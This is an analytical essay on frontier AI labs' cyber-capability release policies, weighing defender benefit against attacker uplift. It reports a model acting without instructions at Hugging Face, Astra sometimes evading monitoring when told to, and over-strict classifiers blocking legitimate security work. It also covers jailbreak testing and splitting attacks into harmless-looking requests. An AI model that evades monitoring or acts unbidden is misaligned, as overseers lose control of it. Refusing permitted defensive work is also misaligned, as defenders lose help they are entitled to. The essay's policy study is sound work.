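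If the decision depends on benefits and marginal risk plays no major part, the two executives can make it alone. It is odd to reserve the extra check for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk, because outsiders can test a rival's model and see roughly what it adds to attackers' options, whereas a forecast of benefits to the world is much harder to verify. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which partly remedies this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not request one for the August report.

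It is doubtful how far any of this applies to cyber capability. The policy has no cyber threshold, and the August report left cyber risks out of its core threat models, a choice Mowshowitz finds odd. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have removed its references to cyber operations because it thought such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though the company gave no explanation. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model it has already publicly assessed for risks from chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. The rule does not exclude advances in hacking, but it does not name cyber attacks among the risks.

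The benefits in these reports are also broader than defender benefit. Anthropic's February Risk Report has a section on the benefits of the company's "operating as a frontier AI company", with headings on beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical and informing the world. According to Mowshowitz, the August report's list includes the company's support for safety legislation, its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test, though Mowshowitz thinks it cannot be objective about this. That conclusion covers the company's whole strategy, and defenders' gains are only one of the benefits counted, so a reader could accept it without knowing whether releasing a particular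 model would make computer systems safer.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic judged Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skill, too dangerous to release and limited it to a small group of major technology companies, to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Anthropic did not rely on a net benefit to justify general release.

### A strong form and a weak form

Net-effect reasoning can affect a threshold decision in two ways. In the strong form, expected defender benefit raises the capability threshold, so a model fairly capable of attacks may never trigger special safeguards. In the weak form, offensive capability alone determines whether a model has crossed the threshold, and defender benefit can then justify releasing it.

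Anthropic's general policy resembles the weak form and counts all benefits. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk from all developers. Readers can then see the gross harm alongside the case for going ahead. Google DeepMind's clause on open weights also takes the weak form, since it allows benefits to justify departing from the recommended level of security.

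Saxe is closer to the strong form. He does not discuss thresholds, but if public access to advanced cyber capability is often good for security, high capability is a poor reason to restrict access. He could accept a threshold that triggered monitoring but would have to oppose one that triggered a limited release. Koessler and colleagues support a more cautious version, in which those who set a limit consider benefits and those who apply it focus on capability.

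Meta's wording makes the threshold depend partly on how quickly defenders patch, so it fits neither form exactly. A company applying it would ask only whether defenders could find and patch critical flaws in time, and would have no reason to subtract unrelated gains, such as faster investigations at a bank, from the harms. The wording accounts for defence without weighing all gains against all harms, and it is easier to check because researchers can measure how long patches take.

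The weak form is also easier to correct. If the promised benefits of a closed model fail to appear, the company already has safeguards and a written assessment of the danger, and it can narrow access. Under the strong form, the company may release several models without safeguards or an assessment before anyone notices that the threshold was too high.

### People who cannot patch

Both forms face the problem of the bank and the small hospital, in which a favourable total hides a large loss to people who cannot repair their systems. Suppose that a release saves each of 900 well-staffed companies $100,000 a year in expected damage and costs each of 100 small hospitals $500,000. The companies gain $90 million and the hospitals lose $50 million, for a net gain of $40 million.

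When a maintainer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. A model that speeds up this comparison makes each patch more dangerous for people who install it late, and defenders who use AI to find more flaws will publish more patches for attackers to study. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months.

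The losses may also spread beyond the hospitals. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to make it profitable to attack barely maintained components such as embedded systems and niche web services. They expect attackers to use these components to reach more sensitive systems connected to them. Even a company that patches everything could then be harmed through a supplier that doesn't. An estimate that treats each organisation separately would miss this damage and make the net effect look better than it is.

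Saxe comes closest to an answer when he calls for defenders to "burn down the security tech debt", meaning the backlog of neglected weaknesses that let attackers into most networks. He wants defenders to become the best at using AI for this work. If they succeeded, fewer people would be unable to protect themselves, and the hidden loss would shrink. The proposal is sensible, but Saxe is describing what should happen after wide release, and he doesn't say who would do the work for an organisation without security staff. Some of the work also doesn't need a frontier model. A hospital can require a second proof of identity at login with tools that have existed for years, so delaying the newest model would not prevent that fix.

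Advocates of netting could also say that well-chosen early users protect everyone else. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw before attackers learn of it, a hospital that installs updates automatically benefits without doing anything. This was the hope behind the limited release of Mythos to companies whose software many other services depend on. The argument is strong for machines that update themselves but weak for an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches. It also supports giving the model to the right people first, but does not show that general release would be safe.

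Welfare economists have a standard reply to this kind of problem, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually pay. In the example, the companies could give the hospitals $50 million and keep $40 million. But a payment nobody makes doesn't help a hospital that has lost its computers, so the reply is convincing only if some of the gain goes into replacing old equipment or staffing shared security teams. Saxe proposes no such transfer, and Anthropic's policy does not specify who must receive the benefits. A company could therefore pass a net-effect test at every release even if the same people lost each time.

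## The case for using defender benefit only to decide who gets access

A company can avoid part of the comparison between attackers' and defenders' gains by giving different people access to different abilities. Under this approach, offensive capability alone determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company considers defender benefit afterwards, when it decides who may use the dangerous abilities.

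### How restricted access changes the sum

Let U be the yearly harm that attackers would add if everyone had the model, and B the yearly harm that defenders would avoid. General release then has a net benefit of B − U. If the company restricts access, a share x of U remains, because some criminals get past the vetting or trick the safeguards. A share y of B also remains, because some defenders get access and others don't. The net benefit becomes

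yB − xU

Suppose, with invented figures, that U is $40 million a year and B is $30 million a year. General release would do $10 million more harm than good annually. If the restrictions let through a tenth of U and three-fifths of B, attackers add $4 million of harm and defenders avoid $18 million, for a net benefit of $14 million.

Restriction also leaves more room for error. In this example, restricted release would do more harm than good only if U exceeded $180 million, 4.5 times the company's estimate. General release would do so if U exceeded $30 million. A company that cannot forecast U and B well can still favour restriction if it is confident that x is much smaller than y.

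Anyone who shares Saxe's optimism about defenders will worry about the benefit lost by restricting access. If U were only $10 million, general release would bring a net benefit of $20 million, compared with $17 million for restricted release. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when attackers would gain a lot from general release, or when nobody knows how much they would gain.

There are good reasons to expect x to be smaller than y. Defenders can usually prove who they are and which systems they look after, while criminals prefer not to identify themselves. A few organisations also maintain the software that everyone else runs, so admitting only those few can preserve much of B. But uplift can be concentrated too, because an attacker who gets through can write an exploit and sell it. A company that admits 1 per cent of attackers may therefore let through much more than 1 per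 cent of U.

### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) contains an early version of this approach. Between August and November 2025, the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 to 76 per cent, and the company began planning as though each new model might reach High cyber capability. It promised to explore tiered access to stronger cyber capabilities for customers who work on defence because, it said, no system could be guaranteed to stop all misuse without "severely impacting defensive uses".

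Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

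Anthropic chose the partners on the basis of defender benefit. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to developers less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to start repairs first. It kept the model from the public for a different reason: it still lacked safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

OpenAI soon criticised limiting access so narrowly, without naming Anthropic. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from April, it argued that restricting such models to "a very small number of approved partners" misses the central challenge, because attackers will use whatever tools they can get. OpenAI proposed levels of access based on trust, the needs of the user's work and defensive impact, with stricter vetting and monitoring for users who wanted more powerful or permissive capabilities. It would give priority to companies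 whose work protects thousands or millions of other people.

By June, Anthropic agreed that too few organisations had access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It still ruled out general release because it had not built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

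Within a week, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. It offered the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it for security work.

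Anthropic justified the public release by saying that its new safeguards were robust enough. Its remark on 2 June that safeguards had to be both strong and precise helps explain the quick change of position. The company described the Fable classifiers as stricter than ideal and expected them to catch some harmless requests. It seems to have accepted less precision to release the model sooner. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model.

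The split also changed what an attacker had to overcome. In April, an outsider had to steal access from one of about 50 organisations. From June, anyone with an account could send requests to a system containing the same model as Mythos 5, so an attacker only had to defeat the classifiers.

In August, Anthropic tried giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do this. Business customers could therefore run Mythos 5 on their own code through Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests fixes for a person to approve. Security vendors began building Mythos 5 into their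 own tools on the same principle.

This method is probably the best way so far to reduce attacker uplift without reducing defender benefit by nearly as much. But a list of flaws is valuable to an attacker even without an exploit. If a customer scanned a copy of someone else's open-source library, the suggested fix would show where to attack. The method therefore still depends on checking whose code people scan. It also doesn't serve defenders who need to test an attack themselves, so Anthropic kept a vetted route to the model. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the Specialized Access tier of its expanded verification programme.

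### The release of Astra

OpenAI had meanwhile expanded Daybreak, the programme through which it gives security teams its cyber models and other tools. On 10 August, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across leading models. Three days before introducing the model, OpenAI had announced it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

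OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with it, describes the trials behind the rating. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or direct its research. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

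Irregular, an outside security lab that evaluates AI models, got a more mixed result. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of them, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 per cent, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its setup and targets differed from OpenAI's, so both results can be right, but the Critical rating rests more on OpenAI's own trials than on Irregular's.

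OpenAI then had to show that people could not easily use these abilities for harm. Its most prominent figure is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had attacking models write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so the comparison is somewhat biased against Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to refuse one attacker's prompts.

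OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in the released product, so the remaining 8.5 per cent does not measure how often an attacker would succeed against all the protections together. That failure rate would be worrying if nothing else protected the model, because an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

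OpenAI held back the most advanced functions. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its setting for vetted defenders. The system card gives the share of tasks that each model completed with and without this setting:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
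| Writing a trial exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which are outside the setting's intended scope. A vetted defender can therefore check whether a flaw is exploitable but does not get an unrestricted hacking tool.

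The programme also shows how hard it is to avoid limiting early access to a small group. OpenAI objected in April to restricting models to a few partners, but in September it restricted Astra's strongest functions in much the same way, while releasing the rest of the model to the public.

### Safeguards or benefit?

The public record indicates that OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on the model's safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI reports that an internal Safeguards Report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's judgement that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The system card does not argue that defenders' gains made up for any remaining risk, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which lists the seven most important points about the launch.

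Defender benefit affected how OpenAI set up access. OpenAI called help for defenders a central pillar of its approach to safety. It tested whether Astra's safeguards still allowed useful defensive work, and designed Daybreak Blue so that vetted users could do more of it. But when caution conflicted with usefulness at launch, OpenAI chose caution, and it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

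OpenAI's published reasoning closely fits the middle position. The company judged capability by offensive tests and the public release by its safeguards, and it used defensive value to decide who should have fewer restrictions. However, outsiders can't see the full Safeguards Report, and the leadership may have considered benefits it did not mention. Anthropic's decisions fit less neatly, because its main policy had no cyber threshold to leave in place.

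### What the December test measured

A later result shows how much capability these restrictions have to contain. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The range simulated a company network with strong security controls and no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network.

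According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. In a real company, staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

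The test therefore gives information about U and almost none about x. It shows what an attacker might do after defeating every safeguard, but not how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Even a Daybreak Blue user has less freedom than the institute had, because OpenAI keeps some blocks in place and still monitors vetted users.

A higher U still matters for a company that relies on restricted access, because restrictions that were good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor. In the invented example, attackers retained a tenth of $40 million in uplift. If a stronger model made U ten times as large and the company left its restrictions unchanged, attackers would add $40 million of harm. That would exceed defenders' $18 million benefit unless that benefit had also grown enough. The result also concerns people outside the access programmes. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew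 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Scoring single requests

Most people who ask a model about security never apply for vetted access, and much of what they ask is harmless. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging each request by its technical content. They worked with security practitioners to develop five scores:

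- Offensive Action Contribution: how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- Offensive Risk: how much harm could follow if the user meant to attack
- Technical Complexity: how much expertise the answer shows
- Defensive Benefit: how far the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation
- Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users: how often legitimate users make such requests

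Suppose a user asks a model to scan private code for common weaknesses. The answer makes a minimal contribution to an attack, because the user would still have to exploit whatever the model found. If the user also asks for an exploit, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user then asks the model to find vulnerable machines online and run the exploit against them, the model would be carrying out nearly the whole attack.

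Defensive Benefit ratings range from negligible to essential. Encrypting a system folder on a remote computer scores negligible. Comparing a network log with lists of known malicious addresses scores significant, because it can reveal many kinds of intrusion. Configuring firewalls, monitoring and protection across a whole organisation scores essential.

A developer can combine the scores into a rule. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its Offensive Risk is low and its Defensive Benefit is at least moderate. More permissive rules use all five scores. The researchers don't recommend one rule for everyone, because organisations differ in how much risk they will accept.

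They ignore the purpose a user states, since attackers can lie about it. In one trial, they told three leading models to collect files from cloud storage that might contain passwords and then clear the audit logs. They sent each model the same instructions with two different introductions, and all three refused one version and complied with the other. A rule based on content would at least treat both alike. It might also have helped Hugging Face's investigators, who only wanted to analyse their logs.

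This method is a form of benefit-netting, but on a much smaller scale than a release decision. A developer considers what one answer would do, without having to forecast how millions of people will use a model. It can also set the rule in advance and check whether the model follows it, which makes the weighing easier to audit but doesn't make the scores accurate. Linder and colleagues describe the scores as structured expert judgement, and their experts sometimes disagreed. The researchers leave automatic scoring of requests to future work.

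In the hardest cases, a developer cannot decide from a request's content alone, because a maintainer and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in identical words. The developer also has to know something about the user. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their scores with tiers of verified access, which would let a developer apply a looser rule to people it has vetted. Attackers can also divide an operation into small requests that each look harmless, so the developer has to monitor series of requests.

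### Maintainers outside the programmes

A volunteer who maintains a widely used image library may be unknown to any AI company. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview or were due to receive it, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic also required new partners to meet its security standards before getting access, which protects the model but favours organisations that already have good security.

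Developers have tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and later set up a fund with $35 million in usage credits, partly for patching flaws in widely used projects. OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries, because many of them cannot operate such models themselves. An intermediary can protect many small organisations at once, but only those it knows about and agrees to serve.

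More access for large companies can even add to a volunteer's work. According to Anthropic, models now find flaws so quickly that verifying, reporting and patching them is the slowest part. If a well-funded security team finds 50 flaws in the image library, the volunteer must handle 50 reports. The best remedy is to send a tested patch with each report, which is why access to outputs is promising here. General release would not solve the problem either, because the volunteer would still lack time and attackers would also have the model.

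### When vetting and classifiers fail

Vetting depends on the right person using the account. A criminal can steal a defender's login, and an employee of an approved company can misuse legitimate access. OpenAI includes compromised trusted users in its analysis of threats to Astra. Individual members of its access programme must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI monitors them afterwards.

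A universal jailbreak can get many kinds of forbidden request past a classifier, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it with others. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they can work at scale, and it keeps records of all traffic to these models for 30 days.

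The results for Astra are also mixed. Four outside groups found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to more of the model's internal reasoning, did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Testing can therefore improve the safeguards, but the searches also exposed gaps that other testers had missed.

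Supporters of restricted access can accept all this, because their argument only requires x to be small. A developer can also ban an account or tighten a classifier after a failure, which it cannot do once it has released open weights. This reply is strong for ordinary crime, where attackers need repeated access to make money. It is weaker for a disaster that needs only one success, such as an exploit that spreads by itself through a common operating system, because the attacker may already have the exploit by the time the developer responds.

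Choosing users carefully does little to stop a model from attacking without instructions, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore added monitoring that can stop Astra if it appears to act outside a user's wishes. But when testers told Astra to evade this kind of monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A restricted release needs protection against the model as well as its users, which assessing defender benefit cannot provide.

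### The cost of waiting for permission

Safeguards that stop attackers also delay defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin answered that, without proper safeguards, the same capabilities could make attackers more effective. That explains why OpenAI accepted the limits, but not how much legitimate work they would prevent.

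Anthropic's figures do not show this either. The company reported that Fable 5 passed a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That average covers all users, including people who write essays or analyse spreadsheets. If security professionals account for 2 per cent of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of their sessions and the average could still be below 5 per cent. A useful measure would cover only defenders' sessions and record how long each interruption delayed a repair.

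Developers can reduce the delay by vetting security teams before an emergency, so that investigators do not have to prove their identity while an intruder is still in the network. Anthropic uses a weaker model instead of refusing outright, which helps with simple tasks, and products that supply patches help people who never need to write an exploit. None of these measures helps a defender who first learns of the programme on the day of an attack.

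Even approved defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Soon after the June release, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), dates the suspension to June and the return of access to July. Even a security team that Anthropic had carefully vetted would have needed another tool during those weeks if it relied on Mythos 5 to repair its systems.

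## The objection that promised benefit can excuse any release

Restricting access lets a company rely less on forecasts, but one that wants a wider release still has to claim that defenders will gain. Some people distrust such claims on principle. They object that companies describe the benefit so loosely that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that supporters of a release can cite attacks as proof that defenders need the model and an absence of attacks as proof that it is safe. They also object that the company judging the benefit makes money if it finds the benefit large enough to justify release.

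Most published criticism is milder than this, and much of it concerns safeguards instead of benefits.

### What the critics have written

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at its High threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 revision by a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objects that this "doesn't really say anything", because the same words would suit any level of capability. OpenAI had said the revision brought "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The framework lists arguments a company could make, such as that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model or that monitors would catch them in time, but AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI never says how certain it has to be that such an argument is true.

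AI Lab Watch criticizes the standard for safeguards as vague. One could extend this criticism to benefits by arguing that a company that will not say how much safety is enough is unlikely to say how much benefit is enough, but AI Lab Watch does not do so. A claim to have met a vague standard can still be refuted. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid the week after its release, hardly anyone would maintain that its safeguards had sufficiently minimized the risk. A promise of benefit with no date is harder to refute, because its supporters can always answer that the gains are still to come.

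The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz comes closer to the full objection. Anthropic's current policy lets the company explain why benefits justify the risks it has found. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions always end up being made by weighing risks against benefits, but he calls writing this into the policy "another step towards in practice not letting risks stop you". He adds that a company can always produce a "self-convincing safety case" if the release matters enough to it. He objects that the policy requires too little of the company making the argument, but he stops short of claiming that no evidence could ever count against such an argument.

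Critics make the accusation of self-interest most directly. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Mowshowitz says of Anthropic's promise to make strong arguments for safety: "They decide what is a good argument." He would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with that decision either. AI Lab Watch expects OpenAI's leadership to get its way even if the company's safety group or board objects.

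Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on safety grounds in August 2026, days after Anthropic said it needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Each company had judged its own models, so outsiders had little basis for deciding whether OpenAI was too cautious or Anthropic too relaxed. Both were preparing for expected stock market listings, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the strength and duration of such safety efforts would depend partly on market pressure.

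There was also a dispute about who at OpenAI judges the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

Still, a company that stands to profit from one answer sometimes gives another. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but it doesn't show that a claim is false.

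### Attacks as evidence for both answers

These critics' objection could be extended to accuse developers of treating both attacks and their absence as support for release. None of them makes that accusation, but arguments in the public debate could be used to support it. Saxe argued for wide access partly because AI had not transformed social engineering. Delangue argued for it after the break-in at Hugging Face because a victim had needed a capable model. Neither contradicted himself, since each used only one kind of evidence, but a company that used both arguments would have a case for release whether or not attacks occurred.

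Probability theory rules this out. Let H be the claim that a release prevents more harm than it causes, and let E be a wave of serious AI-assisted attacks in the following six months. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is how confident someone should be in H if the attacks come, and P(H | not E) is how confident they should be if the attacks do not come. Today's confidence has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a company is 60 per cent confident that a release will help and sees a 50 per cent chance of a wave of attacks in the next six months. If the attacks would raise its confidence to 75 per cent, then six months without them must lower it to 45 per cent. If both outcomes would raise its confidence, it should already be more than 60 per cent confident.

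An attack can be legitimate evidence for releasing a company's model. If the attackers used a rival's model, withholding this one did not stop them, and their victims may have needed better tools. But by the same reasoning, a period with few attacks would weaken the case for release, because defenders would have less harm to avoid. A company could also consistently take the opposite view, treating attacks as a sign that attackers gain a lot from such models and few attacks as a sign that they gain little. Outsiders can hold the company to one interpretation only if it chooses before the results come in.

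### Ratings and revisions

The broadest check on developers' wording is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the low scores are not only a result of applying standards from older industries.

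Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and qualified major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. This is closer to a charge of unfalsifiability than AI Lab Watch's remark, but it concerns promises to control risk. Neither criticism concerns forecasts of benefit. The ratings record only whether a commitment appears in the document, so they are weak evidence of its quality or of what the company does in practice, and they predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

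Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear reason. Anthropic's removal of cyber operations from its main policy looks like an example. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI and Google still test for cyber capability, and wonders whether Anthropic dropped it because its model "would pass every test". Williams and Freund note that the old policy only listed cyber operations as under "active assessment", so Anthropic dropped only a commitment to keep studying them. No one has shown that it did so to make room for an argument from benefit, but the change makes such an argument easier because the policy no longer identifies cyber capability as a danger that the benefits have to outweigh.

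Dropping a category can also be the right decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the problem through other policies. AI Lab Watch, which is harsh about much of the framework, thought the removal was correct. It was less happy that OpenAI had replaced a commitment to have independent third parties audit its test results with a provision for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. It calls the new wording weaker but more honest, since by its account OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

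### What OpenAI published before Astra's release

Astra was the clearest test of OpenAI's wording. The company's rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard", but its 2025 framework described safeguards only for High and left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model.

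On 7 August, OpenAI listed the stricter controls it was adopting, including isolated testing environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. On 18 August, it added that it now required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and networks designed so that a break-in at one point would not by itself open a path to the internet. Its monitoring aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

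These were requirements for developing the model. On 1 September, OpenAI set out two requirements for releasing it. Safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took by itself. In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough, and it released the model two days later.

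Outsiders therefore saw the release standard and the verdict at the same time. The framework tells staff to set an "efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark, for each safeguard. The post reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreaks but gives no pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether 85 per cent would have delayed the release.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The company paused work that did not meet its new controls and continued some work that did. This followed the rule if the controls adopted in early August amounted to the Critical standard, but not if the standard did not exist until 1 September. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so either reading is possible, and OpenAI itself chose between them.

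All this supports AI Lab Watch's complaint about vagueness, but it gives little support to the idea that OpenAI excused the release by promising benefits. OpenAI did say in its 7 August announcement that it believes models like Astra "should help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do", without giving an amount or a date. Its cybersecurity action plan likewise describes the aim of getting the best models to trusted defenders quickly. But the published case for release rested on safeguards and did not depend on those statements.

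### Three replies

People who favour weighing benefits can answer that companies also change capability thresholds under pressure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which plans to rewrite its framework, had concluded that the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Anthropic abandoned its earlier system of safety levels. If companies' freedom to change their minds is a reason to distrust benefit claims, it is also a reason to distrust thresholds.

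That is a fair point, but a change to a framework is easier to see than a change to a benefit estimate. Anyone can compare two versions of a framework. If a company privately raises its estimate of defender benefit from $20 million to $40 million, outsiders can't detect the change unless the company published the first figure. Stelling and colleagues make a similar case for explicit limits on risk, which give outsiders a reference point for spotting any weakening. A published benefit estimate would also give them a reference point.

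Another reply is that companies weigh benefits whether or not they admit it. OpenAI could have kept Astra to itself, which would have been safer in the narrow sense. When it judged that the remaining risk was small enough, it must have thought some benefit made that risk worth taking. Leaving the benefit out of the published reasoning hides this judgement from people who might dispute it.

Strict thresholds can also encourage companies to hide danger. Williams and Freund report that, by Anthropic's own account, its old policy gave it a reason not to find that a model had reached a higher level, because that finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same temptation would exist in cyber testing, since a tester who knows that a "Critical" rating will stop a project has a motive to call a successful break-in ambiguous. A company has less reason to understate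 the test result if it is allowed to admit the danger and then argue that the benefits are greater.

This reply works only if the company shows its calculation. If the company says that benefits exceed risks but gives no amounts, readers learn that someone weighed the two but not what they assumed. A company that can now be candid about danger may instead be tempted to overstate the benefits.

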